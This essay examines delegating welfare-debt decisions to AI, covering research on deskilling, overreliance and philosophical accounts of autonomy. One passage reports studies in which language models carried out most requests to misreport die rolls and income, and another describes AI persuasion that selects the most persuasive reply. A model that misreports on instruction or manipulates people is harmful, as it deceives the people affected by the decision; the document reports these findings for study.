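### Knowing which tasks to keep

An official could keep the files she handles well and delegate the rest, which should give better results than either she or the software would alone. Suppose she has to judge whether each of 100 overpayments is recoverable. Half involve overtime, where she is right 90 per cent of the time, and half involve self-employment, where she is right 60 per cent of the time. The software is right 80 per cent of the time on both.

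| Who decides | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The official decides all files | 75 |
| The software decides all files | 80 |
| She keeps the overtime files | 85 |
| She keeps the self-employment files | 70 |

Delegating helps only if the person delegating knows what she is good at. If she mistakes her interest in self-employment for skill, she will do worse than if she had worked alone.

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested delegation between people and AI on classification tasks where the AI was better than people. People and AI together could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI decided which cases to pass to people. When people decided which cases to pass to the AI, the two together did no better than the AI alone. The researchers attribute this to people's poor knowledge of their own abilities.

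According to the 2019 working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy that the researchers had given them, so dislike of algorithms doesn't explain the result. A strategy such as "delegate the cases you're unsure about" doesn't help much when people are sure about cases they get wrong. The AI, by contrast, benefited even from working with people who performed poorly. A classifier can calculate a probability for each answer and pass on the cases where that probability is low. If its probabilities are accurate, the people who receive those cases only have to be more accurate than the classifier on those cases.

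These experiments predate today's chatbots, and classifying cases is simpler than assessing hardship. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some newer evidence about self-knowledge. When people had access to the chatbot, a 10-point increase in their confidence went with 22 per cent higher odds of being right. So they had some idea of how well they were doing, but they couldn't tell from their confidence when the chatbot was wrong.

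Letting the software choose would spare the official this problem, but she would then see only the files it marked as uncertain. If it were wrong about the tenant's savings but assigned high confidence to its answer, she would never see his file.

### Asking for what one would not do oneself

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 Americans a chance to cheat. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned as many cents for each roll as the number reported, from one to six. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, each instructing it in a different way.

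| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | About 95 per cent |
| Program with rules | States what to report for each possible roll | About 75 per cent |
| Program with examples | Chooses one of three sets of example reports to train it | About 50 per cent |
| Program with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 per cent |

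In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved in almost the same way.

In closed delegation, participants stated a rule for each die roll, so to cheat they had to write something like "if I roll a 2, report a 6". In open delegation, they set a goal with a dial and could ask for profit, leaving the cheating to the program. Köbis and colleagues think open delegation makes it easier for people to cheat without seeing themselves as dishonest. They also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so their explanation is based on what participants did.

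The dial result may overstate cheating. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have appeared honest about 14 per cent of the time. The result held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, but a careless choice would look like cheating under any label. This objection doesn't apply to the drop from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected.

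Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for a person and for a language model. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for at least some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. In a further study, where a tax on earnings went to the Red Cross, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, slightly less than the 85.0 per cent they wanted human agents to declare.

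Human and AI delegates differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. The four language models, all from 2023 and 2024, carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and about 60 per cent in the tax study. A person who delegates cheating to a colleague therefore risks a refusal, which may make her reconsider. The models refused most often when the user's instruction ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective.

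In the housing office, someone in the finance department is more likely to have something to gain than the official is. The department might hesitate to write "treat money already spent on arrears as savings", but it could easily tell a vendor to "maximise recovery" or choose between products by comparing how much each recovers. In an additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose a delegate by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. But participants in these studies kept the extra cents themselves, which a finance officer doesn't, so the effect may not be the same size in a housing office.

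### Performance with the tool and ability without it

People can perform better with a tool while becoming less able to do the task without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore distinguishes using existing abilities from forming new ones. The paper reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found better immediate performance with AI but unchanged or weaker ability afterwards, and that much depends on how people interact with the system. It doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

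People who do poorly without the tool may have lost a skill, may never have acquired it, or may be out of the habit of working alone and would soon recover. The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured the loss directly. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to detect polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

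The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the decline is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, and the review notes that the season, other trends or a different mix of patients could explain the decline. The study also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or only the habit of searching carefully. Doctors used to the AI's alerts might have searched less carefully without them at first, then recovered after a few weeks of working unaided. To establish a lasting loss, researchers would have to withdraw the AI, let the doctors practise and test them again.

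*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on learning a new skill, conducted at Anthropic, an AI company that sells programming assistants. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly gave half of them an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

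According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI scored 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it scored 67 per cent. The paper reports a smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which may have taught them how to find errors.

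The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score (per cent) |
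|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |

People who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. People who had the assistant write all the code were the fastest but learned much less. The groups were tiny, however. Their members also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Only an experiment that assigned people to these ways of working could show whether the method makes the difference.

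The randomised comparison is good evidence that access to the assistant reduced learning during this session. The quiz came straight afterwards, so it doesn't measure how large the gap would be after a month of using Trio. Such experiments are also difficult to run. In two earlier pilots, 25 to 35 per cent of people in the group without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens.

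The results are more worrying for a new official than for an experienced one. If she learns the benefit rules from finished recommendations, she may never practise finding a misread payslip, the housing office's equivalent of finding errors in code. That matters less if nobody needs the skill any more, but if the city relies on her to catch the software's mistakes, delegating may keep her from learning to do so.

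### Answering first and other kinds of friction

One remedy is to require the official to read the tenant's file and record "waive" or "recover", with a reason, before the software shows its recommendation. This keeps her in practice and leaves a record of what she thought before the software could influence her.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't. In Shaw and Nave's experiments,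 people who enjoy such thinking were already less prone to surrender, so the designs may be least effective for the people who are more prone to it.

Answering first also loses most of the time delegation was supposed to save. Suppose the official needs 60 minutes to decide a file herself, 15 minutes to check a recommendation, and 5 minutes to compare her own decision with the software's. Ten files take 150 minutes if she only checks recommendations and 650 if she always answers first. Once she has written "recover", she may also defend her answer even when the software has found a good reason for a waiver.

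In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that a fluent explanation can make overreliance worse, because it satisfies people's wish for an answer and they stop thinking. They propose a different kind of friction, in which several AI agents, including a devil's advocate, present conflicting reasoning and the user has to decide between them. In the tenant's case, she would see one argument that his savings can cover the deductions and another that he has already spent them, with no joint recommendation.

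Xu and colleagues also used software to classify 1,223 research papers on AI and interface design. In early 2026, 67.3 per cent favoured removing effort for the user. This figure describes what researchers write about and doesn't show that adding effort helps. The design is a proposal, and Xu and colleagues admit that a user who looks back and forth between conflicting arguments may be confused rather than thinking hard. They suggest measuring pupil size and brain activity to tell the difference. A housing office could more easily check whether officials catch more planted errors, how much longer they take, and whether they start clicking through without reading.

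The city could also have the official answer before seeing the software's recommendation on only one file in ten, chosen at random. Ten files would then take her 200 minutes, 50 more than if she only checked recommendations. It is unclear whether that is enough to keep her in practice, but the city would at least learn how often her independent answers differ from the software's.

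## Whether delegation is compatible with autonomy

An official who follows good recommendations may decide more files correctly than she would alone and still feel that the decisions aren't hers. Fading skill is part of the problem, but even if she stayed as skilled as ever, we could ask whether she was governing her own decisions when she signed recommendations all day.

### Accounts of autonomy

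A person is autonomous when she governs her beliefs and actions by her own reasons and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares a person to a political leader, who can hold office without real power. A person always makes up her own mind in a formal sense, but addiction or brainwashing can leave her with little control over what she does. Philosophers disagree about which influences take that control away, and why.

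For Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, autonomy depends on whether a person endorses her own motives. The official wants to clear her desk by five o'clock, but she doesn't want this wish to affect how she treats tenants. If she refuses a waiver because refusals are quicker to write, she acts on a motive she would disown, so she isn't governing herself. If she has no objection to the motive, she is autonomous, even if she could not have resisted it. Her attitudes toward her motives needn't be sensible, and it doesn't matter where they came from.

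Endorsement may be too easy a test of autonomy. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which people picked the face they found most attractive and the researchers then handed them a different one. Most didn't notice and went on to explain why they had chosen it. An official could just as sincerely defend a recommendation they had no part in reaching.

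Other philosophers, including John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Susan Wolf, require a person to respond to reasons. She must be able to recognise a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does, and to act on them. An official who refuses every waiver, whatever is in the file, fails this test even if she approves of her own strictness. A related view requires only that she can examine her motives in the light of her other beliefs and desires, and change them if they don't hold up. On this view, indoctrination threatens autonomy because someone who cannot question what her teachers taught her is governed by them.

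Relational accounts add that people need self-respect and self-trust to form their own point of view, and that others can destroy both. If a manager treats every departure from the software as a mistake, the official may come to distrust her sense of what counts as hardship. She can still reason about the tenant's file but no longer thinks her conclusions matter.

None of these accounts equates autonomy with independence. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, whom Cavalli quotes, called the idea of a person free of all external influence "a philosophical fantasy". The official, for example, learned to recognise hardship from colleagues and from years of working on other people's files. Autonomy also differs from having more options. Software that offers the official six repayment plans instead of two gives her more freedom of choice, but she governs herself no better if she always clicks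 on the first. Engineers use the word in another sense when they call a delivery robot autonomous because it runs without an operator, whether or not it has values of its own.

### Autonomy in one area of work

A person can lose control over one part of her life and keep it elsewhere. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) therefore studies domain-specific autonomy, which is self-government within one area of skill or expertise. Within that area, it distinguishes skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments, from authentic value formation, the capacity to form values and preferences that are genuinely one's own.

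Competence includes knowing when to doubt one's tools. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during a scan pauses it because she knows the image will be poor. AI systems seldom give such signs that their output may be wrong. If software misreads a payslip, its summary looks just like the summary of one it has read correctly. Buijsman and colleagues argue that without warnings people can't tell when to rely on a system and when to question it, and so can't reliably tell whether their decisions serve their own aims.

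Values can change and still be authentic. An official may, for example, become more lenient after seeing what an eviction does to a family. But Buijsman and colleagues think a change can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deeper commitments. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people used a language model that favoured one side to help them write about whether social media is good for society. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended towards the model's side. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

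In another study they cite, people who had classified medical images with a biased system kept making the same kind of error after the researchers took the system away. Neither study followed people for years, and misclassifying an image isn't a change of values. Buijsman and colleagues therefore treat a gradual, unnoticed drift in values as a hypothesis that early evidence supports.

They don't object to every loss of autonomy. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may lose nothing important if she writes better programs with an assistant. They worry more about losing control over decisions and values, and propose several ways to prevent it.

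One proposal from Buijsman and colleagues is to build in "defeaters", information that gives the user a reason to doubt the system or to draw a different conclusion. For example, the software could warn an official that a payslip is unlike those in its training data. They give NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted, as an example of a system that lacks a defeater. It counts painkillers that the patient bought for a pet, so a doctor needs some way to learn about the pet. Such warnings would catch unusual files but might miss an error in an ordinary-looking one, and Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence that defeaters help is still lacking.

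Buijsman and colleagues would also give people and machines separate tasks wherever possible, since correcting a machine's work maintains neither attention nor skill. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and further tests followed if either flagged a concern. Buijsman and colleagues report that this saved work and improved detection. A housing office could have the official and the software assess each file separately, then send the files on which they disagree to a second official. Where people and machines must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people regularly practise without the AI.

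To protect values, they suggest friction that prompts people to reflect, and systems that adapt to each user's values so that the user doesn't adapt to the system. The second idea suits a private person planning her savings better than it suits a public official. If the software adapted to one official's severity and another's leniency, the tenant's chances would depend even more on which official handled his file.

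### The argument from replaced judgment

Buijsman and colleagues think good design can make delegation safe for autonomy. A more radical objection would apply to a well-designed system too:

1. A person is autonomous in a domain only if her decisions there come from her own judgment of the reasons.
2. Delegating a cognitive task puts the machine's judgment in place of hers.
3. So delegating reduces her autonomy in that domain.

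Since the conclusion is about degrees of autonomy, the first premise must be that the less a person's decision depends on her own judgment, the less autonomous she is in making it. The argument resembles an older one against political authority. Robert Wolff claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, because a person who has to decide for herself what is right can't also do something just because the state tells her to (Gur 2024, *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*).

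Babushkina's *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* gives a reason to accept the first premise. Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. An AI system with a high reported success rate gives the probability that it is a dog. Unknown to her, the system learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. If the animal is a wolf photographed on grass, the system may classify it as a dog, and she may take it home to her family. Babushkina concludes that a responsible decision-maker must evaluate the reasons for what she does, including her reasons for believing the machine.

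The example shows that blind reliance is dangerous, but not that reliance is always a failure of self-government. Someone who knew how the system worked could check the background of the photograph and then reasonably trust the system.

### Raz on following a better judge

Joseph Raz rejected the idea that authority and autonomy must conflict. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how it could ever be justified to subject one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities are there to help people do what they already have reason to do. It consists of three theses:

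- **Dependence:** an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- **Normal justification:** it has legitimate authority over someone if she would act on those reasons better by following its directives than by following her own judgment.
- **Pre-emption:** its directive replaces the reasons it depends on and isn't simply one more reason to add to them.

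Simple arithmetic supports pre-emption, even though it seems to concede everything to Wolff. In the earlier example, the official correctly judges whether an overpayment is recoverable in 75 of 100 files, and the software does so in 80. If she follows the software only when she agrees with it, she makes the same decisions she would have made alone and gets 75 right. To get 80, she has to accept its answer on files where she disagrees. Treating the answer as an extra reason instead can lead to double counting. If the software recommended recovery because of the tenant's savings, an official who weighs both the savings and the recommendation counts the same £900 twice.

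She could score more than 80 if she knew which of her disagreements to trust, and Raz's theory allows for that. The software might have authority over the self-employment files, where it is better than she is, and none over the overtime files, where it is worse. She can also reject an answer that rests on a misread payslip, because she can see the mistake without repeating the whole assessment.

On this view, the first premise of the argument is too strict. The point of judging reasons is to act on them well, and a person who knows that another judge is better can act on her own reasons by following that judge. Raz limits this to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would exclude the choice of a spouse, even if a matchmaker could choose better.

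Raz was writing about authorities that impose duties, and a software recommendation imposes none. His account of when to follow someone can still apply, but it supports less delegation in the housing office than it first appears to. We can compare how well the official and the software judge recoverability, but we can't do this for hardship because there is no list of correct answers to check them against. So nobody can show in the same way that the software meets the normal justification thesis on hardship.

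The dependence condition may also fail. The official can legitimately consider the cost to the city, but a system tuned to recover as much money as possible leaves out other reasons she must consider. If she followed it, she would be serving the finance department's aims, even if the software was accurate by that department's standards.

A 2007 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports discusses a "partial service" authority, which tells people which reasons are most relevant and leaves the rest to them. The post is about the nature of law, but the idea fits a system that shows the official seven arguments without a recommendation. Raz's test would then apply only to the selection of arguments, and the question would be whether she finds the relevant reasons better with the list than by reading the file herself.

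### Deciding to delegate

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Floridi and Cowls compare six sets of ethical principles for AI and draw from them a "decide-to-delegate" model. Under this model, people govern themselves by choosing which decisions to make and which to delegate, and they should keep that power. They may give up a decision for an overriding reason, such as effectiveness, but they should always be able to take it back. A pilot who switches on the autopilot still governs the flight if she can switch it off again.

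The nature of action gives some support to the view that delegation is compatible with autonomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even someone who follows another person's advice acts on her own judgment that she should follow it. But the entry also calls this merely the form of self-government. A person who once decided, in a moment of weakness, to obey her brother in everything would meet this standard every time she obeyed him.

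Floridi and Cowls therefore need both of their conditions. The person must know how the AI would act when she chooses to delegate, and she must be able to reverse that choice. An official who knows that the software counts arrears as one and a half times as bad as lost money, and who can set it aside, is in a very different position from one who found it installed on her computer. In the running case, the city decided to delegate, and the official decides only whether to go along with the software in each file.

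People can also have the formal power to take a decision back but be unable to use it in practice. Buijsman and colleagues report that NarxCare labels doctors who prescribe more than it advises as overprescribers, and that these doctors can lose their licences or face prosecution. Doctors remain free to disagree with NarxCare, but few would risk those consequences.

Even without such pressure, a person needs some competence to take a decision back. The drop in detection among Polish endoscopists suggests that the official might forget how to read a payslip. She could then switch the software off but couldn't do its job. She may also lose confidence. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors who had relied on AI systems became less sure of their own diagnoses, which would make them slower to reject a bad one from the system. "Overridable in principle", the standard Floridi and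 Cowls set, is therefore too weak. The official controls her reliance on the software only while she can work without it or hand the file to a colleague who can.

A change in her values would be harder to detect than a loss of skill. When she starts the job, she counts serious arrears as twice as bad as the lost money, so she waives a debt whenever she puts the probability of serious arrears above 0.5. The software uses a weight of 1.5 and recommends a waiver only above about 0.67. Her decisions therefore differ from its recommendations on every file between those two thresholds. If that is 15 files in 100, she will notice, and she may well stop using the software.

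Now suppose that over several years her own weight drifts down to 1.5, and the 15 disagreements disappear. When she reviews whether to keep using the software, she finds that its decisions match her own, so she keeps it. The review was meant to check the software against her values, but the software had already helped to shape those values.

Whether this harms her autonomy depends on the account of autonomy. If all that matters is what she endorses now, she is as autonomous as before. If it also matters how she came to hold her values, she is less autonomous, unless she could notice the change and accept it. She could make such a change easier to notice by deciding ten invented files in her first week, recording her reasons, and deciding them again each year. If her answers changed, she could ask whether the software had distorted her judgment or she had learned something from the tenants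 she met.

### Delegating part of the task

Most delegation is partial, but the second premise treats judgment as a single thing that either the person or the machine supplies. If the official spends 40 of the 60 minutes she has for a file on adding up payslips and finding dates, leaving that work to software gives her 40 more minutes to think about what £15 a week would do to the family, or to phone the tenant and ask. Her decision may then depend more on her own judgment of the reasons than before.

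Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, arguing that a device can give someone a capacity for moral judgment that he lacked. They imagine Riku, who cares about other people's feelings but can't read them, so he often doesn't realise that he has upset someone. A helmet that recognises emotions from faces and voices gives him the information he is missing, and he uses his own judgment to work out how to respond.

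Another of their characters, Reko, uses an assistant to plan his busy days. It schedules his tasks, drafts his messages and advises him which commitments to drop, until he feels that his choices come from the device. The two men differ in what they delegate. Riku receives information that he uses for his own purposes, while Reko's assistant determines which of his purposes get any time. Both cases are thought experiments about largely hypothetical devices, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

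It isn't always possible to keep these apart. The Future of Life Institute's *human control principle* discusses one of the principles that Floridi and Cowls draw on. In it, the psychologist Joshua Greene asks how anyone can delegate something to a flexible machine "without delegating everything". Someone who tells an employee to solve a problem relies on many unstated assumptions. "Find the relevant documents" sounds like clerical work, but whoever does it must judge what is relevant to hardship. If the software leaves out the doctor's letter, the official spends her 40 extra minutes weighing the wrong reasons.

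So the second premise is false for some delegated tasks, but true for more of them than people might think. Software that adds up payslips takes over none of the official's judgment about hardship, but software that selects the documents the official reads takes over some of it. The official can limit this loss by finding out what the software leaves out and reading a few complete files for comparison.

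### An adviser that is always right about her

Errors and hidden standards make it hard to see whether delegation itself is the problem. We can remove them by imagining an adviser that always gives the official, within a second, the conclusion she would have reached after long reflection on the whole file.

A defender of delegation can say that a person loses nothing by following an adviser if the outcome fits her values and the advice would change whenever different facts would have changed her mind. When she is tired, she would probably be truer to her values by following the adviser than by thinking for herself.

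An opponent can reply that the advice matches her judgment but doesn't come from it. When the adviser tells her to refuse the waiver, she doesn't know why. If the tenant asks, she can only say that she would have found a good reason if she had looked for one.

How we decide this case determines what we should conclude is wrong with real systems. If the first premise requires the official to do the judging herself, even a perfect adviser makes her less autonomous, so better accuracy won't help. If she remains autonomous as long as the outcome matches what she would have concluded, the premise is false as it stands. The problem with real systems would then be that they misjudge people or change them, which researchers can measure and engineers can try to fix.

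Most plausibly, she keeps one part of self-government and loses another. She still controls what happens in the sense that her values determine it, but she doesn't understand the reasons and can't defend or revise them. That hardly matters when she is choosing between two brands of printer paper, but it does matter when she must explain a refusal to someone.

The example also assumes that there is one conclusion she would have reached. Long reflection might have led her to different conclusions depending on which page she read first or whether she had met the family. Reflecting also changes people. Thinking hard about a hundred tenants may change an official's idea of hardship in a way that receiving a hundred correct answers might not. After ten years, the adviser would have to predict what she would conclude on reflection, even though she no longer reflects. If it predicted what she would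 have concluded when the city hired her, it would hold her to the judgment of her younger self. She could check that it was right about her only by doing the reflecting it was supposed to save her, at least on a sample of files.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

In medicine, researchers are working on something similar for people who can't reflect at all. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a family who may soon have to decide whether a relative should have a feeding tube and a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe that helps a patient breathe. They try to recall any conversation that would show what she would want. Under the usual standard, substituted judgment, they should decide as she would have. Surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, often predict the patient's choices badly and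 find the task very stressful.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would infer a patient's likely choice from surveys of demographically similar people. Critics objected that even a correct prediction would ignore the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp and others therefore suggested fine-tuning a language model on data from or about the patient, so that the prediction would reflect her values.

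The second premise of the argument from replaced judgment doesn't apply to this patient, because she has no present judgment for a machine to replace, though it may apply to her family. And if a decision is autonomous only when it comes from the person's own judgment, no decision about her treatment can be autonomous now, whoever makes it. Others can at most respect the autonomy she used to have. Some philosophers deny that respect for past autonomy is what makes substituted judgment matter. If they are right, a better prediction of her wishes must be justified in some other way, such as by sparing her treatment she would have hated.

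In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to the published objections, which they sort into concerns about technology, data, cost and human relationships. Critics doubted that language models were accurate or consistent enough, and one noted that even the politeness of a prompt can affect the output. Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, have since helped build a similar prototype using different methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6 per cent, which its developers consider at least as good as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

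The accuracy of these predictions is hard to establish. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her preferences. Earp and colleagues want researchers to ask healthy people what they would choose in hypothetical situations, then compare their answers with what surrogates and machines predicted. This is a fair way to compare predictors, but it measures how well they guess what people say in advance, and some people would choose differently once they were ill.

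Other critics worry about privacy, and about training on social media posts, which may not show what a person values. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), in the journal *Critical Care*, questions the pursuit of ever more complex models and insists that predictors must be clinically relevant. Some critics also worry about the effect on families. A daughter who spends an evening trying to work out what her mother would want is doing something for her mother, and she might stop if a computer had already predicted the answer.

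Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, suggests in an article by Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors consult the prediction and give it some weight. This keeps people in charge, but it raises the problem of double counting again. If the daughter's judgment and the model's prediction are based on the same letter from her mother, the prediction doesn't independently confirm her judgment.

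Ballantyne and Style, whom Earp and colleagues cite, make the proposal that best supports the patient's autonomy. The model could draft an advance directive, a document stating her wishes about future treatment, while she was still able to correct and approve it. She would then have endorsed the choices herself, or at least had the chance to. This meets the first half of Floridi and Cowls's principle, because she decides to delegate, but not the second, because she can't take the decision back once she loses capacity.

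### The official's autonomy or the tenant's

Buijsman and colleagues say that most research on AI and autonomy has been about the people affected by decisions, such as job applicants and prisoners seeking parole, whereas they write about the people who make the decisions. The waiver involves both groups, and what is good for one may not help the other.

A tenant who owes £1,170 would be right to prefer an official who signs a recommendation to waive the debt without reading it over one who reads every page, weighs the reasons and refuses without explaining herself. The official who refuses has full autonomy, but the tenant gets only a letter. The official who signs has hardly controlled the decision, but the tenant keeps his money and can go on planning his own life.

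The official's autonomy also has less claim to protection here than in her private life. She is spending public money and deciding about someone else's rent, so she can't justify a refusal by saying that it reflects her values. Her role gives her discretion for a public purpose, so her own judgment matters mainly for what it does for tenants. An official who has worked through the reasons for a decision can recognise when a new fact changes them, explain the outcome and admit a mistake. If a system could do all this better without an official, her wish to decide for herself would be a weak reason to keep her in the role.

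The tenant doesn't make the decision either way, so delegation can't take it from him. But he governs his own life partly by acting on reasons he understands. If he knows the city refused because of the £900, he can send the April statement, and if he knows it expects him to earn more next month, he can explain that the extra hours fell through. A letter with only the outcome gives him nothing to act on, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Losing £15 a week also leaves him with fewer options, which is a serious harm even though it isn't in itself a loss of autonomy.

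The tenant can also delegate, by asking a chatbot to write his page about hardship and signing whatever it produces. His case might be better expressed but less his own, and he could end up defending a claim he never meant to make.

The city would do better to ask the tenant what he prefers, since he can answer questions, unlike the patient in intensive care. This is true even though software might predict from his bank statements that he would rather pay £5 a week for four and a half years than wait and pay £15, and might usually be right about tenants like him.

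## Whether arguing with a machine protects or threatens autonomy

A tenant who knows why the city refused him can contest the reason, and an official who knows the reason for a machine's recommendation can do the same. If the recommendation is "Recover £15 a week, because he had £900 in March", she can check that claim against the April statement. Without the reason, she can only accept or reject the recommendation. Exchanging reasons therefore seems to keep her in charge in a way that a bare answer does not.

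In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey describe an apparent consensus among scholars of argumentation and deliberative democracy that arguing with people respects their autonomy. Someone who argues with you submits her reasons to your judgment, and so treats you as a person who runs your life by your own assessment of reasons. Stevens and Casey then ask whether arguing can also infringe autonomy, and whether people should ask permission first.

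### The autonomy worry

They call the problem the "autonomy worry". It runs roughly as follows:

1. To argue is to present something as a reason, in a way meant to make the other person see it as one.
2. Once she understands a reason, she has no direct voluntary control over what it does to her beliefs.
3. She can govern her beliefs only indirectly, for instance by choosing what to read and whom to listen to.
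4. An argument she didn't choose to hear can defeat those choices, and because beliefs are connected, one change can set off many others.
5. So arguing with her without her consent risks infringing her autonomy.

The claim about control is plausible. After reading the April statement, the official can't decide to go on believing that the tenant has savings. She can look for more evidence, but she can't choose how it will affect her beliefs. The person presenting the argument has much more control, because he picks the moment, the wording and the evidence, and she may have taken in the argument before she knew it was coming.

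Giving someone good reasons can threaten her autonomy if she has chosen not to hear them. Stevens and Casey give the example of a person who can't leave her partner because of her country's oppressive laws. She may have good grounds for refusing to hear evidence that he is unfaithful, and someone who tells her anyway overrides a sensible decision about her own life.

Stevens and Casey reject a general rule that would protect autonomy by requiring consent before giving someone an argument. A person who asks "May I give you an argument that your partner is unfaithful?" has already given the listener some evidence. Stories, explanations and opinions change beliefs too, so a consistent rule would require consent for nearly all conversation, including the request for consent itself.

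Stevens and Casey also think that argument itself gives the listener some protection. An arguer openly presents something as a reason and implies that a rational listener ought to be persuaded, which makes arguing more forceful than telling a story. But everyone knows that purported reasons can be bad, so the listener also receives "due notice" to examine what she hears. Stevens and Casey treat risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. In their view, arguing makes an infringement less likely but more severe if it happens, and they conclude that everyday arguing needs no permission. They don't measure severity or likelihood, so this is a judgment about how the two balance.

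The protection sometimes fails, and they think consent may be necessary when it does. A person may be too frightened or distracted to examine an argument. The topic may be momentous because it concerns her identity or central plans. She may already agree with the conclusion and so tend to welcome more support for it without checking. An arguer can also disguise a disputed claim as an explanation. For example, a screen headed "Why the tenant can afford repayment" assumes the answer to the question the official has to decide. If a listener says she doesn't want to hear an argument, the arguer should normally stop.

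Consent does little to protect the official, because her job requires her to consider relevant reasons whether she likes them or not. She depends on due notice, and she is most exposed when she already leans towards refusing and the system gives her three more reasons to refuse. Consent matters more for the tenant. Suppose the city gave tenants a chatbot that argued they should move somewhere cheaper. He is worried about money, and the argument is about his daughter's home. On Stevens and Casey's account, the chatbot should ask his permission before it starts arguing and stop when he tells it to.

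### When the arguer is a machine

Stevens and Casey's examples involve people arguing with people. Due notice protects a listener only if she can act on it, and some features of AI systems make that harder. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI-driven persuasion, points out that a system can produce many candidate replies and select the most persuasive. It doesn't tire, and it has no reputation to protect in the way a person does. A colleague who misleads the official about a bank statement will find it harder to convince her next time, so he has a reason to be careful.

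A machine's better command of the facts can help the person arguing with it if she can check them. She can check a reference to page 23 of the tenant's file by reading the page, but she may have no way to check a claim that most tenants in his position repay without difficulty.

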